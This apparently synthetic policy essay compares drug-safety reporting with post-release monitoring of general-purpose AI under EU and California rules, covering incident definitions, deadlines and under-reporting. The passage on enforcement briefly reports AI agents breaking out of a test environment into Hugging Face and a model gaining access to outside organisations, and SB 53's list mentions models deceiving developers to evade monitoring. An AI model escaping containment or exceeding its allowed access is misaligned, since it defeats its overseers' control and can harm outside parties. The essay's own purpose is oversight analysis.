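# Drug safety reporting as a model for monitoring general-purpose AI after release

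## Drug safety monitoring and the duties of AI providers after release

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines in use. Drug regulators practise it because the trials before approval are too small and selective to reveal every harm. Much of their evidence comes from spontaneous reports, in which patients, clinicians or others report, unprompted, a harm they suspect a product caused. Since August 2025, EU law has placed a related duty on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These companies, which the law calls providers, must keep assessing and reducing a model's largest risks after they release it.

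Post-market monitoring is the gathering of evidence on a product's risks from its release until its withdrawal. Drug regulators have about sixty years of experience with it and have seen many of its failures. AI providers and the European AI Office, which supervises them, have little more than a year of experience.

### Why harms appear after approval

Studies done before a drug is approved generally include no more than 3,000 people, as Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues note in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (2024). Trials also tend to leave out the youngest and the oldest, people with several illnesses and people who take other medicines. After approval, doctors prescribe the drug to all of these groups, often for longer than any trial lasted and sometimes at other doses.

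The rule of three estimates the highest rate of a harm that a drug trial could miss because of its size. Suppose *n* people take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm. If the true rate of that harm is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the one at which that chance is 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 3,000 people, the limit is 1 in 1,000. A drug that injured nobody in a trial of that size could therefore still injure 2,000 people if two million took it.

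Drug trials are unlikely to detect rarer harms. If a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000, a study of 3,000 people has a 26% chance of including at least one case, and a single case would prove little, because liver failure also occurs in people who never took the drug. A 95% chance of seeing at least one case would require 30,000 participants. European product information classes a side effect as "rare" if it affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients, and as "very rare" if it affects fewer than 1 in 10,000. A trial of ordinary size that finds no cases of a side effect cannot rule out that it occurs at either of these frequencies.

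The same formula applies to tests of an AI model before release. If a developer runs 10,000 test conversations and finds no failure, the true rate may be as high as 3 in 10,000. A service that handles ten million conversations a day could then produce 3,000 failures daily without contradicting the tests.

Even that figure is less reliable than its counterpart in medicine. The rule of three holds for independent draws from the population the rate is meant to describe. Trial volunteers meet this condition imperfectly, but they have the disease and take the drug roughly as later patients will. Developers' staff, contractors or other AI models write the test conversations, which are not a random sample of future use. If the 10,000 conversations consist of 200 scenarios in 50 variations each, and a model that passes one variation nearly always passes the other 49, the tests carry about as much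 information as 200 independent ones. The limit then rises to 3 in 200, or 15,000 per million.

Gaps in test coverage are an even bigger problem. Perhaps 5% of real use is of a kind the tests didn't cover, such as long sessions in which the model operates other software, or conversations in a language that no tester speaks. The clean result sets no limit on how often the model fails in that 5%, so someone has to estimate it by judgement. Tests can also overestimate failures, because testers who concentrate on dangerous requests strain a model harder than most users do. Test results also go out of date faster than drug trial results, because a drug's molecule stays the same for decades, while a provider may change a model, or the instructions and software around it, within weeks of release.

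### From thalidomide to shared databases

Governments began to collect reports of suspected side effects after the thalidomide disaster. The West German company Grünenthal put the drug on sale as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It harmed about 10,000 unborn children, many of whom were born with shortened or missing limbs. The drug caused these defects only when taken during a few weeks of early pregnancy, so no trial in ordinary adults, however large, would have revealed them. Widukind Lenz, a doctor in Hamburg, and William McBride, a doctor in Sydney, independently linked the drug to the defects in 1961, and Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany that November. It had been on sale for four years by then, but nobody had compared cases from different clinics because no authority had been collecting doctors' suspicions.

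Britain responded with the Yellow Card scheme. In 1964 the Committee on Safety of Drugs sent doctors and dentists yellow reply cards and asked them to report any reaction they suspected a medicine had caused, even without proof. The scheme later opened to pharmacists and other professions, and in the 2000s to patients. In 1968 the World Health Organization (WHO) started a programme in which ten countries pooled their reports, because a reaction too rare to stand out in one country might stand out in the combined data. A centre in Uppsala, Sweden, has run the shared database since 1978.

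A single report now passes through several organisations. For example, a woman in Cork might develop jaundice three weeks after starting a new antifungal drug. Her jaundice is an adverse event, meaning any harm that follows use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. Once she or her doctor suspects that the drug caused it, it is also an adverse reaction. Either of them can report it through a form on the website of Ireland's medicines regulator, which acts as the national centre. Its staff check the form, ask for missing details such as the dose or her other medicines, and code the jaundice with a term from MedDRA, the medical dictionary that regulators share. They send the coded report in a standard electronic format to EudraVigilance, the European Medicines Agency's database. A copy then goes to VigiBase, the WHO programme's database in Uppsala, which holds tens of millions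 of reports from more than 150 countries.

If she had lived in Ohio, the report would have gone through MedWatch, the reporting portal of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). If the manufacturer also sells the antifungal in the United States and learns of the Irish case, it may have to report the case to the FDA as well. A single case of jaundice can therefore appear in all three databases, so analysts have to remove duplicates before counting cases.

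Regulators use such reports to change a drug's label or, in some cases, take the drug off the market, even though the data have large gaps. None of the three databases records how many people took a drug without being harmed, and only a small share of harms is reported.

### What the EU rules ask of AI providers

A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks, and other companies build it into their own products. The EU's AI Act requires every provider of such a model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers whose models pose systemic risk have heavier duties. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these duties address large-scale harm, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI,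 cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones on the market. Because capability is hard to write into a statute, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). This threshold partly determines which providers must monitor their models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the relevant rules assumed that these would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years, and they asked the Commission to revise it.

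These experts drafted the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that providers can use to show they comply with the Act. Under Measure 3.5 of that chapter, companies that sign the Code commit to "appropriate" post-market monitoring to learn whether a systemic risk has become unacceptable and whether the risk report they filed with the AI Office needs an update. They gather information about what the model can do, how it tends to behave, what tools and access it has, and what effects it produces. A provider that runs its own product on the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, also has to monitor the model inside that product.

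The measure lists eleven example methods, which signatories must "take into account" but need not all use. Readers who know drug safety can usefully sort these methods by how the provider gets its information. In some, the provider waits for other people to choose to send reports, as a regulator does with Yellow Cards, while in others it looks for the information itself.

| Method in the Code's list | Waits or searches | Source of the information |
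|---|---|---|
| End-user feedback | Waits | Users who choose to write in |
| Reporting channels, which may be anonymous | Waits | Users, employees, outsiders |
| Incident reporting forms | Waits | People who have seen a harm |
| Bug bounties | Waits, but pays others to search | Security researchers and hobbyists |
| Information on breaches of the model's use restrictions and resulting incidents | Either | Complaints, or the provider's own detection |
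| Frequent dialogue with affected groups | Searches | People whom the provider approaches |
| Monitoring of code repositories, known malware, forums and social media | Searches | Public traces of use |
| Privacy-preserving logging and analysis of inputs and outputs | Searches | The provider's own traffic |
| Monitoring of features hidden from outsiders, such as the model's private reasoning | Searches | The provider's own systems |
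| Community-driven evaluations and public leaderboards | Searches, in tests | Volunteers who test the model |
| Support for scientific study of the model | Searches | Universities, civil society, regulators |

The four methods at the top share the main defect of spontaneous reports, which is that most people who encounter a problem don't report it. The searching methods avoid this defect but have different limitations. Community evaluations test the model with new questions rather than observe real use, so they have the same problem that made the pre-release figure of 300 per million so weak. Forums and malware collections show real use, but only the part that leaves a public trace.

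A provider that analyses its own usage logs sees failures and also knows the exposure, meaning the amount of use against which to count them. Drug regulators had to build separate systems based on medical records, such as the FDA's Sentinel, to get anything similar. But logs don't record what happens after a conversation ends. If a user takes the wrong dose of a medicine on a chatbot's advice and falls ill the next day, the provider will probably find out only if somebody reports it. A provider that relied on feedback forms alone, however, would not know how much use the reported failures came from.

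Logs also cover only the traffic that passes through the provider's computers. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, other people run the model on their own machines. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers of such open models may be poorly placed to track their effects, and suggests counting downloads and queries at the companies that host the models. Information about use is scarce for closed models too. The report cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose. Developers averaged 15% for downstream impact, their lowest-scoring area.

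Measure 3.5 also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. This obligation does not apply if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. Providers may not retaliate against evaluators who keep to certain conditions, and generally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. None of the eleven methods gives outsiders as much independence from the company.

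Measure 3.5 has a narrower scope than pharmacovigilance. Medicines regulators want to hear of any suspected reaction, even a single patient's rash, but Measure 3.5 concerns systemic risk, so one user's wrong dose is at most a marginal case. The information also goes to different recipients. The Irish report went to a public authority and then to a shared database, while each provider keeps the feedback and logs it collects under Measure 3.5. Regulators see them indirectly, through updated risk reports or through the separate duty to report serious incidents within fixed deadlines. Without a common form or a pooled database, five companies may each see the same failure twice and dismiss it as an isolated oddity.

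### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Through the AI Office, the Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

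The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, has postponed other parts of the Act but not the start of enforcement for general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk AI systems as December 2027, or August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

The AI Office used its powers quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the office had asked about security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

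By then attention had turned to two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) recounts that the Commission sent both companies further questions in November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The newsletter also describes an open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers. They object that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check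 those declarations.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission is preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

It is uncertain whether the law covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers a laboratory's internal tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The Code calls for signatories to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, including development, but the methods in Measure 3.5 apply only once the model is on the market. This can leave a gap in monitoring for harm that a model does to outsiders before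 its release.

The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool for the public, a secure tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. Unlike the Yellow Card, each takes allegations that a provider has infringed the Act. A person who has suffered a harm and suspects an AI model, but knows of no broken rule, has no obvious channel to use. Britain designed the Yellow Card scheme in 1964 for this kind of reporter.

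### The comparison with drugs

The proposal to borrow from pharmacovigilance began in medicine. In 2021 Peter Embi, a specialist in medical informatics, coined the term "algorithmovigilance" for monitoring and preventing harm from algorithms in health care. In 2024 Balendran and colleagues extended the idea to five practices: evaluation after approval, case reports, standard data, assessment of cause, and sharing information about known harms. They wrote mainly about AI in hospitals but expected the lessons to apply more widely. The California report of June 2025, commissioned by the state's governor, applied the comparison to general-purpose models. It cites FAERS and MedWatch alongside reporting systems in aviation and cybersecurity. It recommends mandatory reporting by developers and voluntary reporting by users, starting with a narrow set of harms. It also warns that compliance can be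 low even where reporting is mandatory, as some evidence on vaccine reactions suggests.

These proposals leave open which steps of pharmacovigilance apply to general-purpose AI, and under what conditions. The steps are defining a reportable event, gathering reports, detecting a possible new harm, judging its cause, measuring its rate, and acting on the result. Each depends on facts that a drug regulator can usually take for granted. The woman in Cork can read the name and batch number of her antifungal off the box. Her doctor knows the dose and the reason for it, and can stop the drug to see whether the jaundice fades. Someone harmed through an AI model may not know which model it was, or that a model was involved at all. However, the provider may still have the whole conversation and can rerun it a thousand times, which a doctor cannot do with a patient.

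## Defining which events to report and what a report must contain

A drug company that learns of the jaundice in Cork has to decide whether the information counts as a report and how soon a regulator must have it. The rules are similar across the large markets because regulators and companies negotiate them in the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The current version, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), took effect in the EU on 18 March 2026.

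### The four elements of a drug report

A report is valid once it contains an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, at least one suspect medicine and at least one adverse event. A patient is identifiable if the company has enough information to believe that a particular person exists, and an age, a sex or a set of initials is enough. Reporters may stay anonymous as long as the company knows that a real person made the report. "Twenty patients had a rash" is not a valid report until the company can tie the rash to one specific patient, and a social media username alone doesn't prove that anyone exists. These requirements keep out invented cases and help staff notice when the same patient is reported twice through different routes.

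A valid report can still lack information needed to assess it. *Adverse event reporting practices in drug-resistant tuberculosis facilities across South Africa* describes 78 reports from ten facilities. Of these, 65 had all four elements, but 54% of the forms omitted the patient's HIV status and 90% omitted information about other illnesses, which an assessor would need to judge whether the drug caused the event. Regulators accept incomplete reports because the four elements are enough to open a file, and staff can ask for the rest later. Requiring more fields would stop some people from reporting.

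Staff keep the reporter's own words and add a term from MedDRA, so that a computer can count "yellow eyes" and "jaundice" together. MedDRA has five levels. The lowest contains everyday phrases, each linked to a preferred term at the second level, here "Jaundice". The next three levels are progressively broader groups, in this case "Cholestasis and jaundice", "Hepatic and hepatobiliary disorders", and "Hepatobiliary disorders", which is one of 27 classes at the top level. An analyst can count at a narrow level to find an unusual effect, or at a broad level if doctors have described the same liver injury under different names.

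### Serious, unexpected and due within 15 days

An adverse event is serious if it leads to death, threatens life, causes or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting disability, or is a birth defect. An event threatens life only if the patient was in danger of dying at the time, not if a more severe form of it might have caused death. An event is also serious if it is judged to be an "important medical event", such as dependency on the drug or convulsions that did not lead to a hospital stay.

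An event is unexpected if the product's label does not list it, or lists only an event that differs in nature, severity or level of detail. Liver failure is unexpected if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes. A death from a listed reaction is also unexpected unless the label states that the reaction can kill. If a company is unsure, it must treat the event as unexpected.

Companies must send an expedited report of any event that is both serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days of "day zero", the day on which anyone working for the company, including a contractor, first has the four elements. New medical information starts a new 15-day period for a follow-up report. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* (Bernaus and Bournissen, 2026) compared five regulators and found that rules for less urgent events vary more. The EU also requires reports of serious reactions that are already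 on the label within 15 days, and of non-serious reactions from Europe within 90 days. The FDA lets companies put both kinds in periodic summaries.

### Why suspicion is enough

A spontaneous report counts as a suspected reaction even if the reporter gives no opinion about the cause, because people rarely write to a drug company about an illness they think is unrelated to the drug. ICH applies a stricter rule to cases that a company solicits, for example when its nurses telephone patients in a support programme, because people who are asked about their health will also mention minor illnesses such as colds. The company submits a solicited case only if the reporter or the company considers a causal link at least "a reasonable possibility".

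A reporting system should not require proof that a drug caused an injury, because a single reporter can rarely supply it. The evidence against thalidomide lay in the resemblance between cases in different clinics, and nobody can compare cases that doctors withhold until they have proof. Leaving a correct suspicion unreported is also the worse mistake, because it may delay a warning by months, while a mistaken report takes up some of an analyst's time. Accepting reports without proof does fill the database with coincidences, so the number of reports is never the number of injuries the drug caused.

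### Serious incidents under the Code of Practice

For general-purpose AI, the nearest equivalent to the expedited report is Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. It concerns serious incidents, which the AI Act defines as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death meets this definition, so Commitment 9 covers injuries to individuals that are marginal under Measure 3.5.

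| Result of the model's involvement | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights (its trained parameters) | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights duties | 15 days |

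Under Measure 9.2, the initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, the provider's response, and any action the provider recommends to the authorities. An analysis of root causes, including the inputs, the outputs and any safeguards that failed, can wait for later reports. So can any related pattern from the provider's monitoring, such as data on near misses (serious incidents that could have happened but did not). Providers state what they do not yet know, send updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and file a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Providers keep the records for at least five years.

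The 60-day limit is weaker than it looks because it starts only when the incident is resolved, and the Code sets no deadline for resolving it. An incident counts as resolved once the provider has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the risk. Until then, the main pressure on the provider comes from the four-weekly updates.

The Code also lacks a test of expectedness. A drug company can check events against the drug's label and prioritize those that are not listed. AI models have no label that lists known harms in agreed terms, so a repeat of a familiar failure has the same reporting deadline as a new kind of failure. Providers may combine similar incidents in one report if they meet the first incident's deadline.

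The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Lawyers at act legal remark in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that one would expect a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Providers have less help with borderline cases. The European Commission (2025) drafted detailed guidance on serious incidents for high-risk AI systems, but expressly excluded general-purpose models.

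### Suspected "with reasonable likelihood"

A provider must report if its model led to one of the listed harms, or if the provider establishes a link between them or suspects one "with reasonable likelihood". Neither this rule nor the drug rule requires proof. In ordinary English, a likelihood is more than a possibility. A 5% chance that a drug caused an injury might pass as a reasonable possibility, but few people would call it a reasonable likelihood. Neither text gives a number, so the difference may be small in practice.

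It matters more whose suspicion is enough to require a report. Suppose a widow writes that her husband stopped taking his heart medicine because a chatbot told him he no longer needed it, and that he died. If she had written to a drug company about one of its drugs, her letter would have contained the four required elements, and the company would have had 15 days to report the case, whatever its own doctors thought about the cause. An AI provider can read the conversation, conclude that the husband had already made up his mind, and decide that no report is due. The provider may well be right, but nobody outside the company sees the cases it decides not to report.

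A higher threshold is defensible because some filter is necessary. Roughly 4.8 million people die in the EU each year. If one in twenty of them had used a chatbot in the week before, 240,000 deaths would have followed use, nearly all of them unrelated to it. Drug safety reporting relies on the reporter's judgement as the filter, whereas the Code leaves the decision to the company that would have to answer for the harm. Providers could keep the threshold and still correct much of this weakness by recording each allegation they reject, with the reason, and sending the AI Office regular totals.

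### California's narrower list

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The summary in the California Legislature's *CA SB53* describes a reporting mechanism at the state's Office of Emergency Services that is open to members of the public as well as developers. What they can report is a "critical safety incident". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote the four kinds:

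- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

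California's law gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Mayer Brown, 2025). The widow's case would normally fall outside all four of California's categories, although in the EU it could require a report within ten days. California's law does cover a model that deceives its developer without hurting anybody, if the deception raises catastrophic risk enough, while the EU's definition requires actual harm. New York's amended RAISE Act uses California's definition.

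It is hard to tell from outside how well this works. The Office of Emergency Services' first annual anonymised report is not due until 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. The reports will leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety or security.

### What to make compulsory

The three regimes differ in more than their lists of events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies reporting in nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and identifies seven choices that every designer of a reporting system faces. The table applies this framework to drug safety reporting, the Code and SB 53.

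| Design choice | Drug reports | Commitment 9 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: learning or accountability | Mainly learning | Both | Both |
| Who reports to whom | Patients, clinicians and companies to regulators | Providers to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Developers and the public to a state agency |
| Type of incident: safety, security or rights | Safety | All three | Safety and security |
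| How far the risk has developed | Mostly actual harm | Actual harm; near misses as supporting data | Actual harm, and one kind of deception before harm |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for companies, usually voluntary for others | Mandatory under the Act; the Code is one way to comply | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for the public |
| Anonymity | Confidential | Provider known to the authority | Developer known to the agency; published reports anonymised |
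| What follows a report | Analysis, warnings, changes to the label, withdrawal | Questions and possible corrective measures | Annual report to legislature and governor |

Wei and Heim warn that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to require opposite choices. A company that fears a fine, for example, will report less candidly. They also show how companies can exploit a loose definition. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then did not disclose thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Companies could exploit the phrase "reasonable likelihood" in the same way.

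Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), propose requiring developers to report a few precisely defined, severe events and letting anyone report the rest voluntarily, much as the California report does. Their main reason is capacity, since broad criteria produce so many trivial and inconsistent reports that reports of dangerous events get lost among them. Narrow duties also cost companies less, which makes honest compliance more likely. The compulsory duty falls on developers because they know most about how their models fail. The regulator would review the definitions regularly and widen them as it learned, as California did when it added biometric data to its breach notification law.

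As a rough calculation, suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and one in 10,000 complains of harm each month. At 20 minutes each, reading those 10,000 reports would take about 3,300 hours a month, or 22 full-time staff, for one provider. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's whole safety unit to grow to 100 people. Software can sort many of the reports, but a person still has to read the ones it flags.

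Narrow definitions can miss harms nobody has thought of, which monitoring after release is supposed to find. This risk is greater when a definition restricts how the harm occurs than when it restricts only the outcome. In 1957 no regulator would have listed missing limbs as an expected drug injury, yet today's criterion of a birth defect would cover them because it specifies an outcome, regardless of how the drug causes it. The EU's definition of a serious incident works in the same way. SB 53 restricts the kind of event as well as its severity, so a new way of causing a single death could fall outside it.

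Outcome criteria still miss harm that is slight in each case but large in total. If a chatbot leads millions of people to sleep a little less or to put off seeing a doctor, there may be no single case that anyone would call serious. Gailmard and colleagues rely on voluntary reports and periodic review for such harms. But reviewers can widen a definition only if they see evidence of harms it leaves out, so the design depends heavily on voluntary reports. The EU's provision for voluntary reporting is less firm. The Code commits providers only to telling users and other outsiders about direct channels for reporting serious incidents, "if available". Gailmard and colleagues concede that reporters must be able to recognise a reportable event, and that a focus on severe events could draw resources towards more speculative harms. They add that this focus does not make existing harms such as bias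 less important.

### A report on a chatbot harm

Suppose a man in Ghent is prescribed methotrexate for arthritis. It should be taken once a week, and taking it daily can be fatal. In March 2026 he asks the assistant in his health insurer's app how to take his new tablets, and the assistant's answer is one tablet a day. Eight days later he is in hospital with mouth ulcers and very few white blood cells. His daughter finds the conversation on his phone and reports it. The form, completed with the insurer's help, might look like this.

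| Field | Entry | Counterpart in a drug report |
|---|---|---|
| Person harmed | Man, 61, Ghent | Patient |
| Reporter | His daughter, who has seen the conversation; email address | Reporter |
| Harm | "Sores all over his mouth"; low white cell count. Coded as mouth ulceration and leukopenia | Event, in the reporter's words and in MedDRA |
| Seriousness | Hospital admission, 11 March | The same |
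| Product | Assistant in the insurer's app | Brand name |
| Model and version | Daughter: unknown. Insurer: provider, model name and dated version | Active substance and batch number |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) | Text in use on 3 March, including an instruction to keep answers short | Formulation, loosely |
| Tools | Search of the insurer's medicines pages; no result | Other medicines taken at the time |
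| Memory | Note saved in January: takes his tablets every morning | Medical history |
| Date and time | 3 March 2026, 20:14, Brussels time | Date of treatment |
| Transcript | 14 messages, exported from the app | Dose |
| What the person did | Took one tablet a day for eight days | How the patient took the drug |
| Other explanations | Pharmacy label hard to read; kidney function unknown | Other possible causes |
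| Outcome | Recovering | Outcome |

Sidhu and colleagues recommend that reporters mark uncertain entries as known, estimated or unknown, which suits a daughter who is piecing events together afterwards.

An investigator can use a batch number to find other patients who took medicine from the same batch. No single entry on this form serves that purpose. The version comes closest, but it is useful only if dated or numbered, because a provider can replace the model behind a product and keep the product's name. Even two people using the same version may in effect have used different products. In this case, the instruction to be brief may have led the model to omit a warning, the failed search left it to answer from its training, and the saved note about morning tablets may have suggested a daily dose. An investigator who knew only the version would look for a fault in the model and could miss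 all three possible causes.

The date and time are probably the most useful technical details a lay reporter can give. If the insurer and the provider log every change, they can use the time of the conversation to work out which version, system prompt and tools were in use. The time is not enough when a company is testing two versions on different users at once, so the investigator then needs an identifier for the conversation.

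Existing forms cover these details unevenly. Sidhu and colleagues found that the Commission's draft form for high-risk systems has fields for a serial or batch number and for software versions, while the OECD's framework gives more weight to how and where people use a system. Their own template requires the model's name and version and has a field for its autonomy and its links to other software, but its section on the systems involved has no separate field for the system prompt, the memory or the transcript. Measure 9.2 requires only "the model involved", which, according to the Code's glossary, can mean a particular version, with its own fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, "as the context requires". Requiring the exact version and configuration would be better.

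Without the transcript, the investigator has only the daughter's summary. The man may never have named the drug, he may have misread a correct weekly dose, or he may have ignored the assistant's warning. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, and the investigator cannot rerun the conversation to find out which occurred. The provider or the insurer may hold a copy, but if they delete ordinary logs after 30 days, a report filed in May about a conversation in March comes too late. The company that receives a report should preserve the log that same day, before anyone judges the report's merits. Because the log contains the man's health data, the company usually needs his consent or another legal basis to pass it on, even though his daughter filed the report.

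If the model is entered as "unknown", the complaint also may not reach the model's provider. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a public authority. The daughter will most likely write to the insurer. The insurer may have bought its assistant from a software firm that rents the model from another company, and each may be unwilling to name its supplier. Under the drug rules, the reporting period starts when a contractual partner acting for the company has the four elements. Under the Code, it starts when the provider itself learns that its model was involved, so a complaint can stay with the insurer for months without any deadline running. If four other apps use the same model, an analyst who sorts reports by app will see five seemingly unrelated products.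 A code in every exported conversation, readable only by the provider and the regulator, would identify the model without revealing the supplier to competitors.

### Towards a shared vocabulary

The methotrexate report uses MedDRA to describe the injury, but there is no equally detailed and widely used vocabulary for the assistant's error. In 2024 the OECD still called "AI incident" an emerging term. It has since proposed a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, and the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems is meant to align with that framework where possible. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, but the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, also includes alleged harms and near-harms, so counts from the two sources measure different things.

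Sidhu and colleagues sort existing classification schemes by what they describe. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy records why a system failed and marks each cause as known or potential. The harm framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology records the resulting damage. The MIT AI Risk Repository has one scheme for causes and another, with seven domains and 24 subdomains, for harms. The AI Incident Database hosts all of these, but nobody has applied any of them to its whole collection.

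Sidhu and colleagues consider conflicting definitions the more serious problem, because definitions fix legal duties, and they see some value in having several taxonomies that answer different questions. That seems right for research, but for routine reporting somebody has to choose one taxonomy and train people to use it consistently, as regulators did with MedDRA. The level of detail also matters. With only 24 categories, the methotrexate answer would probably be filed under false information along with a wrong train time, and a cluster of dangerous dosing errors could go unnoticed among thousands of harmless mistakes. Very fine categories scatter similar cases, and categories tied to a particular technology go out of date. MedDRA's several levels and regular updates ease both problems for medicine.

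An AI vocabulary would also need a rule for counting incidents. A drug report concerns one patient, but if one faulty update gives 400 people the same wrong dose, a database could record one incident or 400. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open question. It makes sense to record both, with one identifier for the update and a separate report for each person harmed, because engineers need to know how many updates were faulty and anyone estimating the damage needs to know how many people were harmed.

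## Estimating and reducing under-reporting

Definitions and forms are useful only for harms that somebody reports. The reporting fraction, the share of harms that reach the reporting system, is low for medicines, and nobody seems to know what it is for AI. Drug safety researchers have spent decades trying to measure and raise the fraction for medicines, and they have had more success measuring it than raising it.

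### How much goes unreported

Researchers measure under-reporting by collecting a fuller count of reactions and checking how many of them reached the reporting system. For example, they might spend a few months reading the notes of every patient on a set of wards, or questioning all the patients of a general practice. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, meaning that only about 6 in 100 reactions were reported. The middle half of the rates ranged from 82% to 98%.

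Doctors in general practice were somewhat better at reporting serious reactions. In five studies, their median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. Hospital doctors seem to have done no better when a reaction was serious, since the median in five hospital studies was still 95%. In another 19 studies, each on a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, the median was 85%.

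Papers still cite the 94% figure twenty years later, but individual estimates vary widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* gives two examples. Canada had 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin detaches in sheets, over six years, and the national programme received reports of 4% of them. At one Australian centre, 81 patients had severe skin reactions, and staff reported 71.6% of these cases. Doctors are unlikely to overlook either condition, so severity alone does not explain the difference.

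Even the intensive count is incomplete, because researchers who read patients' notes find the reactions they know to look for. If nobody yet suspects that a drug damages the heart, those cases are missing from both the reports and the intensive count. Doctors are more inclined to report a reaction that surprises them, which tends to reduce this gap, but they first have to suspect the drug.

### Why multiplying up is unsafe

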